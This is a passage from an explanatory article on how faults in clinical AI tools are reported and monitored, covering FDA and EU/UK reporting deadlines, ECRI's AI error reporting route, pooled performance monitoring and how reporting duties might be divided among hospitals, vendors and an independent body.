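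If one of the 240 patients is seriously injured because the nurses never got an alert, the hospital has two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. The regulator may therefore first hear of the fault 44 days after the hospital recognised the injury. A programme of this size loses about 10 alerts a day to the fault, so 20 others of the same size using the app would lose about 8,800 in those 44 days if the vendor did nothing. If nobody is injured, the hospital has no duty to report, and the manufacturer has to judge how dangerous a repeat would be.

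These deadlines are for reports to the regulator. If a manufacturer starts correcting devices already in use because they pose a risk to health, a separate US rule requires it to tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting.

### AI outside the device rules

The FDA's reporting requirements apply only to medical devices, and much clinical software is not legally a device. US law excludes software that only transfers, stores or displays data, and this exclusion probably covers the app in the example. The AI model that reads the weights may be a device even if the app that broke it isn't.

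The law also excludes some decision support software for health professionals. To be excluded, the software must not analyse images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The FDA reinterpreted these conditions in 2022 and again in 2026, and Price calls the boundary complex and contested. Scheduling tools are also excluded, and scribes that only draft notes generally are too.

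The AI tools that staff encounter most often are among those least likely to come under mandatory reporting. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, respondents encountered AI scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the record (31%) and chatbots or other language-model assistants (31%).

### What reaches the regulator

The FDA collects device reports in a public database called MAUDE. According to research that Price cites, manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports and voluntary reporters submit only 0.7%.

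The database contains little information about AI devices. Price describes a study by Boris Babic and colleagues of all reports linked to AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Five devices accounted for 98% of the reports, and most reports described the problem only as a "malfunction". The FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026. Five products can't plausibly have had nearly all the faults, so a lack of reports about a device is very weak evidence that it works.

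Even a detailed report may not show whether AI was involved. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI and that another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

The heart failure example shows why. A patient arrives in hospital with fluid on the lungs, and the incident report records that the patient got worse at home. Nothing in the event points to an app, because the fault was visible only in the repeated weights of many patients. Someone has to compare the incident with the monitor's records to make the link, so it helps if every incident form lists the AI tools that handled the patient's data, with their version numbers.

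Gradual decline in performance fits the reporting form even less well. MAUDE collects reports of single events that caused or could cause harm, and Price notes that even a perfect MAUDE would hold only a fraction of the information needed to judge performance. If a model's calibration slips because the patient population has changed, a manufacturer can argue that the device still meets its specifications and that there is nothing to report.

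Almost a third of all MAUDE reports also miss their deadline, most of them by more than half a year. Price also cites a finding that 43% of recalls of AI devices happen within a year of clearance. For those devices, a report six months late may miss most of the period in which it could have helped.

Early reports matter because hospitals are often the first to test a device thoroughly. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Yet Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

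### Patient-safety organisations

A hospital that doesn't have to report a malfunction to the regulator can still report it to a patient-safety organisation, which gathers reports from many providers and looks for patterns. US law keeps reports to federally certified organisations confidential and largely out of court, which makes it easier for hospitals to be frank. Reporting to one of these organisations doesn't replace any report that the law requires.

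ECRI runs such an organisation with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and it has gathered more than 8 million reports. Since 1972, ECRI has also run a separate Problem Reporting Network for medical devices, which is free and confidential. In August 2026 it added an explicit route for reporting suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. This route accepts reports about any AI tool used in care, including scribes and other software outside the device rules.

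ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report with recommendations to manufacturers, providers and regulators. The hazard report could bring Amira's warning to a programme she has never heard of. The first reports about AI had arrived by mid-November, according to Health Data Management.

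Reporting is weakest at the first step, when someone has to suspect the AI. In ECRI's survey, 31% of respondents had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common errors are. But if a third of the people responsible for safety can't say whether they have seen an AI error, a voluntary reporting system will miss many errors.

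Even staff who recognise an error may not report it. According to TechTarget, ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where people don't feel safe to speak up. A shorter form would help with the first problem, and a monitor that records the tool, version and time would leave staff less to fill in.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, encourages this kind of reporting. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals keep monitoring AI tools after launch and watch the riskier ones more closely. It also recommends reporting AI safety events confidentially through existing channels, such as patient-safety organisations, with identifying details removed. The guidance was published as voluntary advice, not as an accreditation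 standard. Removing a hospital's name protects it, but other hospitals still need to know the product, the version and the kind of data feed to judge whether they have the same fault.

### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor each product throughout its life and to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead to death or serious harm. Covering indirect harm matters for AI because AI usually causes harm through a decision that someone else makes.

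Great Britain introduced similar rules on 16 June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

| | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | 2 days | 2 days |
| Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days | 15 days |
| Hospital's duty to tell the regulator | Depends on national law | Generally voluntary, through the Yellow Card scheme |

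These are deadlines, and manufacturers must report sooner if they can. A report about the faulty app might therefore reach a European regulator in half the time the US allows, if the app counts as a device in Europe.

Both sets of rules also require *trend reporting*. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Trend reporting suits AI better than reporting single events, because hospitals' control charts and CUSUMs can show such a rise. But a manufacturer can count only the incidents it hears about, so the duty has little effect if hospitals don't share their charts.

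The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Providers must monitor how their systems perform in use. Hospitals must monitor the system according to its instructions, tell the provider about risks, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so that manufacturers don't have to report the same injury twice.

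For AI in medical devices, the Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays the start to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December 2026, the duties therefore do not yet bind hospitals that use AI devices, although the device regulations already bind the manufacturers.

The UK regulator is also testing ways to supervise AI in use. Its AI Airlock, which opened in 2024, is a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies and the regulator work through problems that existing rules handle badly. The pilot included the FAMOS monitoring platform, and a second round followed in 2025. Taking part doesn't amount to approval, and the Airlock creates no new duty to report.

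### From incident reports to shared monitoring data

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments by 1 December on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request, which imposed no duties, asked how organisations detect changes in input and output, which data they use, and how they combine automatic monitoring with human review.

The American Hospital Association replied on behalf of nearly 5,000 member organisations (AHA, 2025). According to 24x7, it urged the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and deal with hospitals' lack of resources.

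More than a year later, the US still has no general requirement to share monitoring data. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or other content. It proposes assessing risk on two axes and testing competence before sale in a way loosely modelled on the training of doctors, according to Edwards (2026), in *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*. In October the agency set its priorities for the next 12 months, which include finishing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices through their life and drafting guidance on generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) has the full list. The FDA is also researching monitoring tools itself, as its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* explains.

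The most direct step is a contract with ECRI to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. In his talk on 18 November, Schabacker said that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names.

Yesil (2026) reports in the blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards and reports. Yesil calls this a nationwide real-time surveillance system, whereas Schabacker describes only a framework still to be built. Yesil doesn't say which devices ECRI will cover or whether an alarm at one hospital would reach the others. If ECRI needs a full 12 months of data after recruitment ends, the results won't be complete before spring 2028.

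#### What pooling can and can't detect

Sharing data automatically doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a fault, and it can make detection much faster. The clinic in the earlier example, which sees five patients with the condition a week, needs 18 weeks to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%. If ten such clinics pool their results and a faulty update affects them all, they need less than two weeks.

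If the fault affects only one of the ten clinics, pooling their data slows detection. Average sensitivity falls by one point, from 85% to 84%. By the same formula, detecting this drop takes about 8,000 patients with the condition, and the ten clinics together would need three years to see that many. The affected clinic would find the fault from its own data in 18 weeks. A shared dashboard therefore has to show each site separately as well as the total.

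Numbers also leave out how people use a tool. A study that Price cites found that most reports to the FDA about AI devices concern technical problems, but that problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. A dashboard might show that fewer nurses are opening alerts, while a nurse could report that the alert now covers the medication list on the screen. A good system needs both shared data, which can reveal faults that nobody has noticed, and voluntary reports, which can help explain them.

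#### Confidentiality and liability

Federated monitoring, in which only totals leave the hospital, protects patients' privacy better than a shared store of records. Still, if a weekly total shows one missed cancer at a small hospital, local people may be able to work out whose it was. The dashboard can hide very small counts or combine several weeks, but this slows detection.

Hospitals and vendors also worry that shared data will be used against them in court. A monitoring chart that crossed its limit in March could help a patient injured in May argue that the hospital knew about the fault. Under US rules, a device report is not an admission that the device caused harm, but this does not settle how a court would treat an alarm that nobody investigated. This fear gives hospitals a reason to avoid looking for faults, behavior similar to the "strategic ignorance" that Owens and colleagues describe.

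Price regards mandatory disclosure of safety problems as almost entirely good, because developers and hospitals already have a legal duty to keep their systems safe. He would also require them to share what works well, such as a better workflow. That requirement could discourage innovation if competitors copy the results for free. Price doubts this, since hospitals improve their methods mainly to treat patients better, but he presents his view as an intuition, not a finding.

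### Who should carry the duty

Organisations of doctors and hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible, arguing in comments on the FDA's generative AI paper that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telemedicine lobby group, also called for manufacturers to be held accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). Manufacturers also control updates to their models.

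But a vendor may not see a hospital's local data, and it has a commercial reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favour. MAUDE already depends almost entirely on manufacturers, and its reports about AI are sparse and often uninformative. If vendors had a stronger duty to report, they would need access to hospital data, and someone independent would need to check their reports.

Only hospitals can find many local faults, because they have the patient outcomes and know their own data feeds, but the work is expensive. Price cites an estimate that validating one kidney model and fitting it into a hospital's workflow costs $90,000, compared with about $215,000 for developing it from scratch. Insurers rarely pay for monitoring. If hospitals alone had to monitor these tools, large academic centres could do it, but small hospitals might have to give up useful tools or complete the paperwork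 without really monitoring them.

An independent body with no product to sell could compare products. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test models before launch and keep checking them in use. ECRI's contract is a step towards a similar role. Such a body depends on others for its data, though, and can't switch off a tool on a ward. It would also need steady funding that doesn't come mainly from the vendors it assesses.

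Responsibilities are best divided according to what each party can see. Hospitals should check their own data feeds and outcomes and pass on confirmed faults, while vendors should compare sites, warn every affected customer and report to the regulator. An independent body should pool the results and check vendors' accounts against them. This works only if a warning still gets through when one party fails to report it, so hospitals should be able to report directly to the independent body.

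Someone still has to pay for the hospitals' share. Price suggests that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the largest US public insurance programmes, could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals share performance data. The agency already ties some hospital payments to readmission rates. In the meantime, a hospital's purchasing contract can require the vendor to warn all other customers within, for example, two working days of confirming a fault.
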